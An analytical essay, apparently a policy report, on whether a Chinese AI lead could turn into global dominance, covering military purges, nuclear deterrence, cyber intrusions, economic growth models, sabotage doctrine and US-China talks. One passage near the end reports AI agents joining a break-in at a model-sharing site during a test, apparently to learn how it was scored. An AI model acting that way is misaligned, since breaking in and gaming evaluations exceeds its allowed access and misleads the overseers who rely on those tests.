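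Generals could also restrain Xi by telling him that a war would go badly. Some analysts believe that Zhang Youxia and Liu clashed with him over how fast the PLA's services could learn to fight together, though no outsider knows whether they did. Their successors may be less candid. Morris, an Asia Society analyst, told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that new commanders would assure Xi that the invasion plans were ready even if they knew otherwise.

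John Culver of the Brookings Institution argues that Xi's lack of faith in the PLA helps deter an invasion of Taiwan, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. But this restraint fades once Xi has generals he trusts. Joel Wuthnow, whose argument Lim summarises, expects the danger to be greater in the late 2020s, when Xi will have more capable commanders with less standing to contradict him. Several American AI executives expect transformative AI at about the same time.

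AI could make the PLA even more obedient. Xi's orders now pass through several layers of officers, any of whom can delay them, misunderstand them or falsely report success. An AI command system could send targets directly to drones and show Beijing which units had obeyed. A single crew controlling 80 drones would also replace many pilots who might otherwise have followed a rebellious general. Nouwens thinks the leadership could turn to AI command to get around disloyalty if corruption among senior officers continues.

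The PLA's insistence on human command suggests that its officers would resist handing command to AI. Lim thinks they insist on it partly to protect their own standing, and they control much of the information an AI command system would need. Xi may not trust the technicians who would run the system either, since the Information Support Force has lost its political commissar, probably to the purge.

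### Taiwan

AI would help the PLA most in a war over Taiwan, which is close to Chinese airfields, missiles and repair yards. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) warns Americans not to take too much comfort from the PLA's problems. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, built equipment for landing troops without a port and strengthened dozens of air bases against attack, and purges do not undo these preparations.

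The PLA's worst weakness near Taiwan is submarine and anti-submarine warfare, which Jones and colleagues call its "Achilles heel". American submarines could sink many of the ships carrying an invasion force. This is probably why so many of the PLA's AI requests concern sonar, underwater microphones and the recognition of small objects in the sea. If AI made American submarines much easier to find, Beijing would lose one of its best reasons for caution. The data for this AI would come from sensors, so false reports from frightened officers would do little harm.

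The United States will use AI under the sea too, and Jones and colleagues want it to build large numbers of cheap underwater drones. An invasion would also depend on the PLA's weakest skills, which are coordinating its army, navy and air force and finding and hitting targets that nobody had planned for. Culver notes that China has many ways to punish Taiwan that need far less coordination. One is a blockade, which would be easier to enforce with AI that tracked every ship approaching the island.

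### Beyond the island chains

The PLA is a serious threat to American forces along the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and increasingly as far out as Guam. Farther away, it has few transport aircraft and supply ships, and almost nowhere to repair or refuel them. Its acknowledged facilities abroad are a base in Djibouti and a joint centre at Cambodia's Ream naval base, while the United States has more than a hundred overseas bases.

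China's ability to operate far from home could grow slowly, judging by its aircraft carriers. It has three, and the Pentagon expects it to aim for nine by 2035, while the United States already has 11. Navies generally need about three carriers to keep one on distant duty, because the others are in repair, in training or on the way. China could therefore keep about one carrier far from home today, and about three in 2035 if it reaches nine.

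AI could plan the PLA's supply routes or predict engine failures, but the PLA would still need a foreign government's permission to use a harbour in the Atlantic. Japan, Australia and the Philippines have mostly chosen to work with Washington. A Chinese breakthrough in AI might frighten some countries into changing sides, or lead others to host more American troops.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, because the PLA can launch them from inside China. In the campaign that American officials call Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers got into American infrastructure, where they might be able to cause disruption in a war. With much better AI, the PLA's Cyberspace Force could attempt this against many more power stations, ports and telephone networks at once. Such attacks could do a great deal of harm, but the PLA could not use them to occupy American territory, and America would still have its nuclear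 weapons.

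## How could a Chinese lead in AI become global dominance?

The PLA could not occupy the United States, but Beijing might be able to make another country obey it without occupying it. If China did get well ahead in AI, it could try to disarm its rivals, threaten their power and water supplies, outgrow their economies, or make them depend on Chinese technology. The table shows how large a lead each route might need and which step is most likely to fail. The leads are rough guesses, because nobody has tried any of this with advanced AI.

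| Route | Lead it might need | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming nuclear rivals | Several years | Destroying every weapon that could hit back |
| Cyberattack | Months | Turning blackouts into obedience |
| Outgrowing the world | Five to 20 years of much faster growth | Stopping other countries from copying |
| Dependence | Years without a good competing product | Keeping customers from switching |

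### Disarming a nuclear power

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays Perry World House published with the research organisation RAND, the political scientist James Fearon explains why nuclear weapons are such an obstacle to dominance. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. That makes North Korea very hard to invade, although it has only 2% of China's population and 7% of America's. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country defending its independence will usually accept more risk than one trying to take it away.

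To avoid nuclear retaliation, China would need to destroy almost every American nuclear weapon in a surprise attack, or stop almost every missile the Americans fired back. The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, and planners commonly assign two warheads to each silo. Attacking the silos alone would therefore take 800 warheads, more than China's whole stockpile, which the Pentagon put in the low 600s in 2024. China is building more warheads, but satellites can detect new silos during construction.

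Submarines are harder to destroy because they move and hide. Suppose ten American missile submarines are at sea and AI gives China a 95% chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% each, there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. A single submarine can carry 20 missiles. With four warheads on each missile, that is 80 warheads, and a missile defence that stopped 90% of them would still let eight through.

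This calculation treats the odds for each submarine as independent. In practice, a method that found one might find them all, or the same decoy might fool it every time. Beijing could not rehearse the attack to find out which would happen.

Amodei is not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against a "country of geniuses". He suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear-armed submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

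Fearon has an answer to most of these threats. A country that fears for its submarines can add decoys. It can also disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. A hack would probably disable that system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Blinding the warning satellites would make it harder to launch missiles from silos before they are hit, but a submarine at sea can fire back after the attack.

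Missile defence has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Some of these countermeasures would take a long time. Fearon repeats a suggestion that the United States could hide missile submarines in Lake Superior, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. But the current submarines need about 11 metres of water, and the St Lawrence Seaway, the route in from the Atlantic, only takes ships that need about eight, so the navy would have to build new submarines beside the lake. If China's AI improved within months while America's defences took years, there could be a dangerous period before those defences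 were ready.

China would face delays too. Even with an excellent design for an underwater sensor, it would have to build thousands of them and place them in distant oceans before they could detect anything there. To dominate the world, China would also have to deal with Russia, India, Britain and France, and attacking only the United States would put all four on full alert.

Fearon therefore has the stronger case that a first strike would not succeed, at least for a lead of a year or two. But he overstates it when he concludes that AGI "will not" undo the nuclear revolution, because his arguments show only that it is unlikely to. He also concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that one could.

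### Winning without a nuclear war

Amodei also worries that China could attack a nuclear-armed country without first destroying its warheads. With an overwhelming drone army, China might bet that its victim would rather lose than start a nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes a "strategic monopoly" on power from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state has the upper hand in any conflict short of nuclear war.

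Whether an American nuclear threat would deter China depends on what China was trying to take. An American president might not risk a nuclear strike on Los Angeles to get back an uninhabited reef in the South China Sea, but the threat would be much more believable if Chinese drones were landing in California. China could therefore use superior drones to take disputed territory near home, piece by piece, without gaining any control over the American government.

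Drones might not favour the attacker even there. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more, because an invading force has to cross open ground or water where defenders can find and hit it. But he thinks a sudden, one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications could help an attacker a great deal, though perhaps not for long.

### Hidden access to infrastructure

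China has already taken the first steps towards cyber coercion, according to American security agencies. In February 2024 they said the state-sponsored Volt Typhoon hackers had got into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept their access for at least five years in some cases. The hackers relied on stolen passwords and on tools already built into the victims' computers, which left little malicious software to find. They also sent their traffic through hijacked home and office routers so it looked ordinary.

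The hackers spent about 300 days inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Such utilities hold few secrets worth stealing, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt equipment in a crisis or war. Beijing denies involvement, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If so, the intrusions were probably meant to keep the United States out of a war in East Asia.

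To turn this kind of access into global power, China would need to get into thousands of networks, learn how the equipment in each one works, stay hidden, and be able to damage much of that equipment at once. AI could help with all of this, particularly with learning the equipment, since utilities use many different machines that few hackers understand. Amodei thinks the country with the most powerful AI could break into other countries' systems even if AI generally favours neither attack nor defence.

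Beijing would then have to make a threat, and the plan would probably fail at that point. Washington might not believe the threat without proof, but if Beijing proved its access by cutting power to Denver, every American utility would start searching its network. Blackouts also don't reliably make governments give in. Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to the Ukrainian grid since 2022, and Ukraine has kept fighting.

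A much worse cyberattack, one that left whole cities without water for months, would bring back the risk of nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they could answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Cyberattack still needs the shortest lead of the four routes, because attackers can copy software instantly and don't have to build factories. But defenders can copy software too, so once American companies had AI as good as China's, they could use it to find the intruders and repair the flaws. Fearon also points out that a government can't be sure its own systems haven't been compromised, which should make it more hesitant to start a complicated military operation.

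### Outgrowing everyone else

China might gain dominance without attacking anyone if its economy became much larger than all the others put together. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out how this could happen. Once AI and robots can do most jobs, a country can spend its output on more chips and robots, which do the work of additional people and produce still more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, represents this with the equation

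*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose China begins with 60% of world output and the rest of the world with 40%. By the time the equation makes China's output infinite, everyone else's has only tripled. No real economy becomes infinite, but a moderate advantage in size could become an enormous one.

China is well short of 60%, with 16.6% of world output in 2025 (Statistics Times, 2026). Projections for 2026 give about the same share, based on Chinese output of $20.7 trillion (Bursa, *The world's largest economies in 2026*) and world output of $123.6 trillion (Voronoi, *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*).

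The time China would need to reach 90% follows from ordinary compound growth. A country with 90% of world output produces nine times as much as the rest of the world. If China's share is now *s*, and its output grows by a fraction *g* a year relative to everyone else's, it reaches 90% after

ln(9(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| China's growth relative to the rest of the world | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
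|---|---|---|
| About 8% a year | 21 | 49 |
| 20% a year | 9 | 21 |
| Doubling every year | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The first row roughly matches China's boom, when its share rose from 1.57% in 1987 to a peak of 18.5% in 2021. So even a repeat of one of the fastest rises in economic history would take half a century to reach 90%. To grow 20% a year relative to the rest, China would have to grow almost 24% a year if other countries grew by 3%. The last row would need robots that build robot factories very quickly.

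Growth rates like these are not enough for global dominance by themselves, because other countries can trade with one another. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to stop trading with the rest of the world and still outgrow it. By its count, the United States and its allies already have more than half. If they traded freely among themselves and had similar AI, they would outgrow China, according to its equation.

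A large lead in AI could raise China's share of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought thinks China's might pass 50% if the country led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

Even then, China would have to stop other countries from copying its inventions, which Forethought considers the weakest part of the argument. Foreigners can take a robot apart, hire people who have worked on it or distil Chinese AI models. Suppose China's economy doubled every year, but copying let other economies double every two years. China would then take 11 years to reach 90% of world output, twice as long as if the other economies didn't grow.

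Forethought expects technology to leak out of the United States partly because most of the world's factories are elsewhere, so American AI would have to teach foreigners how to build things. This applies less to China, which has enough factories to keep more of the work at home. However, Chinese companies earn a lot by selling machines abroad, and Beijing's draft rules would still let them publish AI models. A government trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop much of this trade and accept slower growth for a while.

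If China did pull ahead, it might make its lead permanent by capturing the sun's energy in space. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would have far more than any country that stayed on the ground. Rivals would presumably notice the launches, and Forethought is unsure whether the leading country could take nearly all of the energy or only a share in line with the size of its economy.

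Wealth alone would still not give China command over other countries. The United States is hundreds of times richer than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. A China with 90% of world output could buy almost anything other countries were willing to sell, and perhaps build the sensors and missile defences it couldn't afford before. But it would need one of the other routes to make a nuclear-armed country obey.

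### Dependence on Chinese technology

Beijing's most visible effort to spread its influence over AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founding agreement, signed in July, promises to uphold the UN Charter and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua does not mention WAICO having any power to give its members orders.

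WAICO's founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and reportedly Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views of the organization. It could be a rival to the United Nations, set up to write standards and tie countries to Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Or it could complement the UN, which held its own first global meeting on AI governance in Geneva the same month and also wants to give poorer countries training and computing power. Graylin thinks the first view is right about Beijing's intent and the second is right about what WAICO will do.

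The benefits China offers other countries are small so far. The training places that Xi offered in Shanghai come to about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and he also promised cooperation centres with Southeast Asia and the African Union. These offers may earn China some friends and help Chinese companies sell their products, but they would not persuade a country such as Brazil to give Beijing control over who governs it.

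China's power over a country that depends on its AI is limited by how long that country would take to switch. Suppose that losing Chinese AI would cut the country's output by 5% until it found a replacement. If finding one took two weeks, the country would lose about 0.2% of a year's output, which most governments would accept rather than obey a foreign power. If it took two years, the loss would be 10% of a year's output, and many governments would at least negotiate.

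A rich country can switch suppliers quickly under pressure, as Germany did with Russian gas. Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports in 2021 and stopped deliveries through its main pipeline in 2022. Germany paid high prices for gas from elsewhere and opened its first terminal for shipped gas that December. It also kept sending weapons to Ukraine.

Customers' dependence on Chinese AI would give Beijing something closer to command over them if it could switch the technology off from China and nobody else sold anything nearly as good. It could switch off a closed model running in a Chinese data centre, but not an open-weight model on a customer's own server. The danger would be greatest for a government whose police, army and power grid all ran on such a closed model, because its leaders might be unable to organise resistance without it.

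Influence could also work without threats. Amodei suggests that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without creating a clear moment for a nuclear response. For example, ministers who asked a Chinese model for advice every day might slowly adopt Beijing's opinions. Fearon expects AI propaganda mainly to make people more divided and distrustful, because many groups would be producing it at once. Neither has direct evidence about AI that powerful. The large powers are already suspicious of Chinese technology. India banned TikTok in 2020, and Washington spent years trying to force the app's sale. Quiet influence seems much more likely to work in a small country with few other technology suppliers.

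China also depends on foreign chips, and Washington can threaten that supply. Beijing has no such leverage over anyone through Huawei's chips, which people in the industry told Graylin were about two generations behind.

### How rivals could break the lead

If China led in AI, American companies would probably be close behind and have far more chips. This matters most for the slow routes to dominance. China could not outgrow the rest of the world or fill the oceans with sensors in seven months, so it would need its AI to widen the lead before the American companies caught up.

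Espionage could also close the gap, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect it to make any AI advantage short-lived. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disagrees, arguing that once AI systems do all the research, no human researchers will know the secrets or be able to sell them. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo, although somebody probably would, given the stakes.

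The best-known proposal for such an attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain unbeatable AI, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to strike before a rival succeeds rather than retaliate afterwards.

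A government would start with spying and covert tampering, such as spoiling a training run and making it look like an accident. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks. Delaney's restatement of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that it might finally bomb the computers or the power stations that supply them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they give off so much heat, and China has only a few of the largest ones, so American planners would have a short list of targets.

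Critics have found several problems with this plan. Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of them:

- **Speed.** They propose that governments should act when a rival's AI begins doing AI research entirely by itself. David Abecassis objects that it might then reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most projections say months to years.
- **Motive.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow it down, because it would have to spend money and effort on protection.
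- **Escalation.** The same RAND critics fear that a government with bad intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race itself, and that inspections and agreed warning steps would reduce it.

Their answer on escalation is the least convincing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only missiles could still threaten them. An American president would then have to decide whether to bomb a data centre in a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads. Cyber sabotage is safer but causes a shorter delay. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. But even a short delay could be enough to erase a lead of only a few months.

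China could use sabotage too. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Perry World House's collection, notes that a state that already had AGI might attack its rivals to preserve its advantage. Intrusions like Volt Typhoon's would suit this purpose well, since American data centres need electricity and water. With a small lead, China would find it easier to delay American AI by a year than to make Washington obey, and the delay might give it time to try a slower route to dominance.

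RAND has also published a less aggressive approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to an enemy's AI-enabled forces. The main countermeasures to a first strike, such as decoys and isolated command systems, fit this approach and would be useful whoever took the lead in AI.

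### A world divided into blocs

If China led in AI but couldn't disarm or outgrow its rivals, the world might split into blocs. Amodei compares this outcome with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell's novel about three superstates that can't defeat one another. China might dominate its nearest neighbours, such as Laos, and supply AI to friendly governments farther away. The United States and its allies would still have their own AI and nuclear weapons, so China would have very little power over a country like France.

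Many countries would try to stay out of both blocs. Indonesia and Brazil trade heavily with both sides, and joining an organisation in Shanghai doesn't oblige them to stop buying American software. Russia has joined too, but it has more nuclear weapons than China and would not take orders from Beijing. China's bloc would probably be looser than the Soviet one, which the Red Army held together.

Nuclear weapons would help keep such a division stable, because neither side could safely conquer the other, but unequal growth could upset it. If the American bloc kept more than half of world output and stopped its technology from leaking, it might outgrow the Chinese bloc in the way Forethought describes. Chinese leaders would then be the ones considering sabotage or a desperate war.

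The Cold War division of the world ended after crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and Prague in 1989 and the authorities chose not to shoot. An autocratic bloc with powerful AI might use it to prevent such crowds from forming, so the bloc could last much longer than the Soviet one did.

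## Is China a greater risk than other actors, and does racing it reduce the risk?

An American government or company with decisive AI could use the same routes to global dominance as China, and Americans are closer to having such AI. Whether China is still the greater risk depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

### Three probabilities

To dominate the world with AI, an actor must get decisive AI before anyone else and then use it to overcome them. The table multiplies the chances of these two steps by the chance that an actor with such a lead would attempt dominance. The numbers are invented. The "American actor" could be a future president or the head of an AI company.

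| | Gets it first | Attempts dominance | Succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| American actor | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.0144 |

China is the slightly greater risk by these estimates. If the American actor's chance of making an attempt were 9% instead of 8%, its total would rise to 1.62% and the order would reverse, and nobody can tell 8% from 9% on a question like this. If each of China's three numbers could be wrong by a factor of two, their true product could be from about 0.2% to 12%.

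Accounting for severity can reverse the order again. If the 9% is right but Chinese dominance would be twice as bad as American dominance, China's score doubles to 3%, against 1.62% for the United States. Chinese dominance would need to be only about 8% worse to put China first. However, an American who set out to rule the world would probably have bypassed American democracy first, so comparing the two countries as they are today exaggerates the difference in severity.

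The two risks also add together, for a total of 2.94% in the table. China accounts for about half of that, so removing the Chinese risk entirely would leave the other half.

### Would an American actor try?

The main reason to rank an American actor higher is that American companies have the best models and most of the chips. The low figure for an attempt also depends on the law continuing to restrain whoever controls them, and legal safeguards can erode. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "internal dictators".

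People who rank China higher can reply that the United States has independent courts, competitive elections, a free press and rival AI companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman give back the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War. In 2013 newspapers published Edward Snowden's evidence that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the practice two years later. A company that tried to take power would face competitors with models nearly as good, and the government could cut off its electricity.

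These safeguards are real, but they can be slow. The steel case took eight weeks, and the agency had collected phone records for years before Snowden's leak. The safeguards would work better against someone who needed years to turn an AI lead into power than against someone who needed a month. They also protect Americans better than foreigners, since American courts rarely stop a president from using force abroad.

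### The case for staying ahead

Even if China is the greater risk, that does not mean the United States should race it. *Against racing to AGI* defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing government avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow those of its rivals.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for an American lead in 2024. He argued that a country 12 months ahead can spend six of them making its models safe and still be first, which a country only one month ahead can't do. He expected the leader to use part of its lead this way, then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position.

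Other supporters say safety research depends on progress in AI, because researchers learn more about controlling very capable models when they have such models to study, and because the models could do much of the research. If so, slower development would also slow progress on safety.

The argument about time is a good reason to want a lead. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and a racing government will be reluctant to do so. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also think Aschenbrenner skipped a difficult step, because China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, or refuse its terms afterwards.

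### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing China. The first is that the United States could lose. A race might lead Beijing to give most of China's chips to one project, which would make China a much stronger competitor than it is now.

The second danger is war. A government that expects its rival to get decisive AI has a motive to strike first. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win, and one might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a country would strike first, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and few would want to attack a country with nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be most likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

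The third danger is that people lose control of the AI, in which case neither country wins. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite a report by the evaluation group METR on a July 2026 incident, in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

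Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why a race would make this worse. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next. Safety tests also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them. Aschenbrenner could answer that AI systems will soon do far more research in a month than people do now, but in a close race, developers would be tempted to use those systems to build the next model rather than to study the current one.

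On the invented numbers, if racing cut China's chance of being first from 10% to 5% and raised the American actor's from 60% to 65%, the combined risk of dominance would fall from 2.94% to 2.31%. Racing would then be worthwhile only if it added less than about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad war or loss of control. If Chinese dominance were twice as bad as the other outcomes, the limit would be about 1.4 points. Someone could therefore believe that China is the foremost human risk and still oppose racing it.

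### What if the other side races anyway?

Supporters of racing often say the United States has no choice, because China will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this claim by scoring each outcome for one country. They intend the scores mainly as a ranking.

| Outcome | Racers' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting that a lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
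| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The racers' scores form a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Under the final scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but racing is still better than being the only one not to race.

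The final scores therefore favour restraint only if one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. Let *p* be the chance that China races if the United States does, and *q* the chance that it races if the United States does not. Racing is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and restraint is worth 3 − 3*q*, so restraint is better when

*q* < 2*p* ÷ 3.

If China were certain to race if the United States did, American restraint would be the better choice only if it lowered the chance of China racing to below about 67%. Restraint seems likely enough to do this, since there is little sign that Beijing is racing now.

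Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that human extinction could be much worse than losing to a rival, a possibility their scores leave out. If a race made extinction likely enough, racing would be a mistake even against a country that was certain to race.

### Two ways to be wrong

The United States could start a race with China by wrongly believing that one was already under way. If Washington sped up for that reason, Chinese officials would see American companies rushing ahead and hear American politicians promising dominance. Beijing might then order a crash programme of its own, which Americans would take as proof that they had been right all along.

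Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

Wrongly believing that a rival is showing restraint can also be dangerous. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, and Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

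China could hide an AI project in the same way, and the project might need much less time to become dangerous. However, the project would need data centres, which satellites can photograph, and China would start with far fewer chips than the Americans have. As long as that gap lasts, Washington would probably have time to find out if it was wrong to believe that China was holding back. But a secret discovery that made chips much less important would be harder to notice.

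### The talks of autumn 2026

If the United States and China could agree on limits and check them, neither would have to guess at the other's restraint. They have already agreed on one narrow principle. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks of 2026 have been broader but less specific. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

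Five days later the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version still says "AI".

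In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side has promised to slow down. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of the talks due in November.

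When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position does not fit the common American picture of Beijing as the side that would refuse limits, but he gave up little by taking it, because a country that is behind benefits from rules that hold back the leader. The phrase can also evidently justify quite different policies, since China's commerce ministry had said it wanted AI to remain "under human control" when it defended its draft export restrictions in October, as Chan Ho-Him reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

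So the talks show that the two governments can agree to warn each other, which is much easier than agreeing to limit themselves. The Cold War gives some reason for hope, because Washington and Moscow signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after agreeing to set up their hotline in June 1963. But they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

A limit on AI would need a way to catch cheating, such as inspections, and a penalty severe enough to deter it. Even on the racers' own scores, racing alone is worth only one point more than mutual restraint, so a penalty of more than one point would remove the incentive to cheat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits could last forever, because better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed even if talks on limits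 fail, since each country would want the other's AI to stay under control.

### Chip controls without a race

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September proposal left out chip export controls. The two governments could therefore discuss AI safety without first settling their dispute over chips. One can also support chip controls without supporting a race, as Dario Amodei does, because controls make an American slowdown safer.

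Trump has sometimes done the opposite, promising to win the race while allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take those sales as a sign that the American government is not racing consistently. Some people want both export controls and a race, while others want neither because they think controls provoke Beijing.

Controls do have that drawback. Officials in Beijing who believe Washington wants to hold China back will see the controls as part of a race, whatever Americans say. Washington could make its intentions more credible by accepting limits on its own developers that China could verify, or by offering to sell China more chips in return for limits that Americans could verify. Either step would probably require American companies to move more slowly than they could. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American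 leadership.
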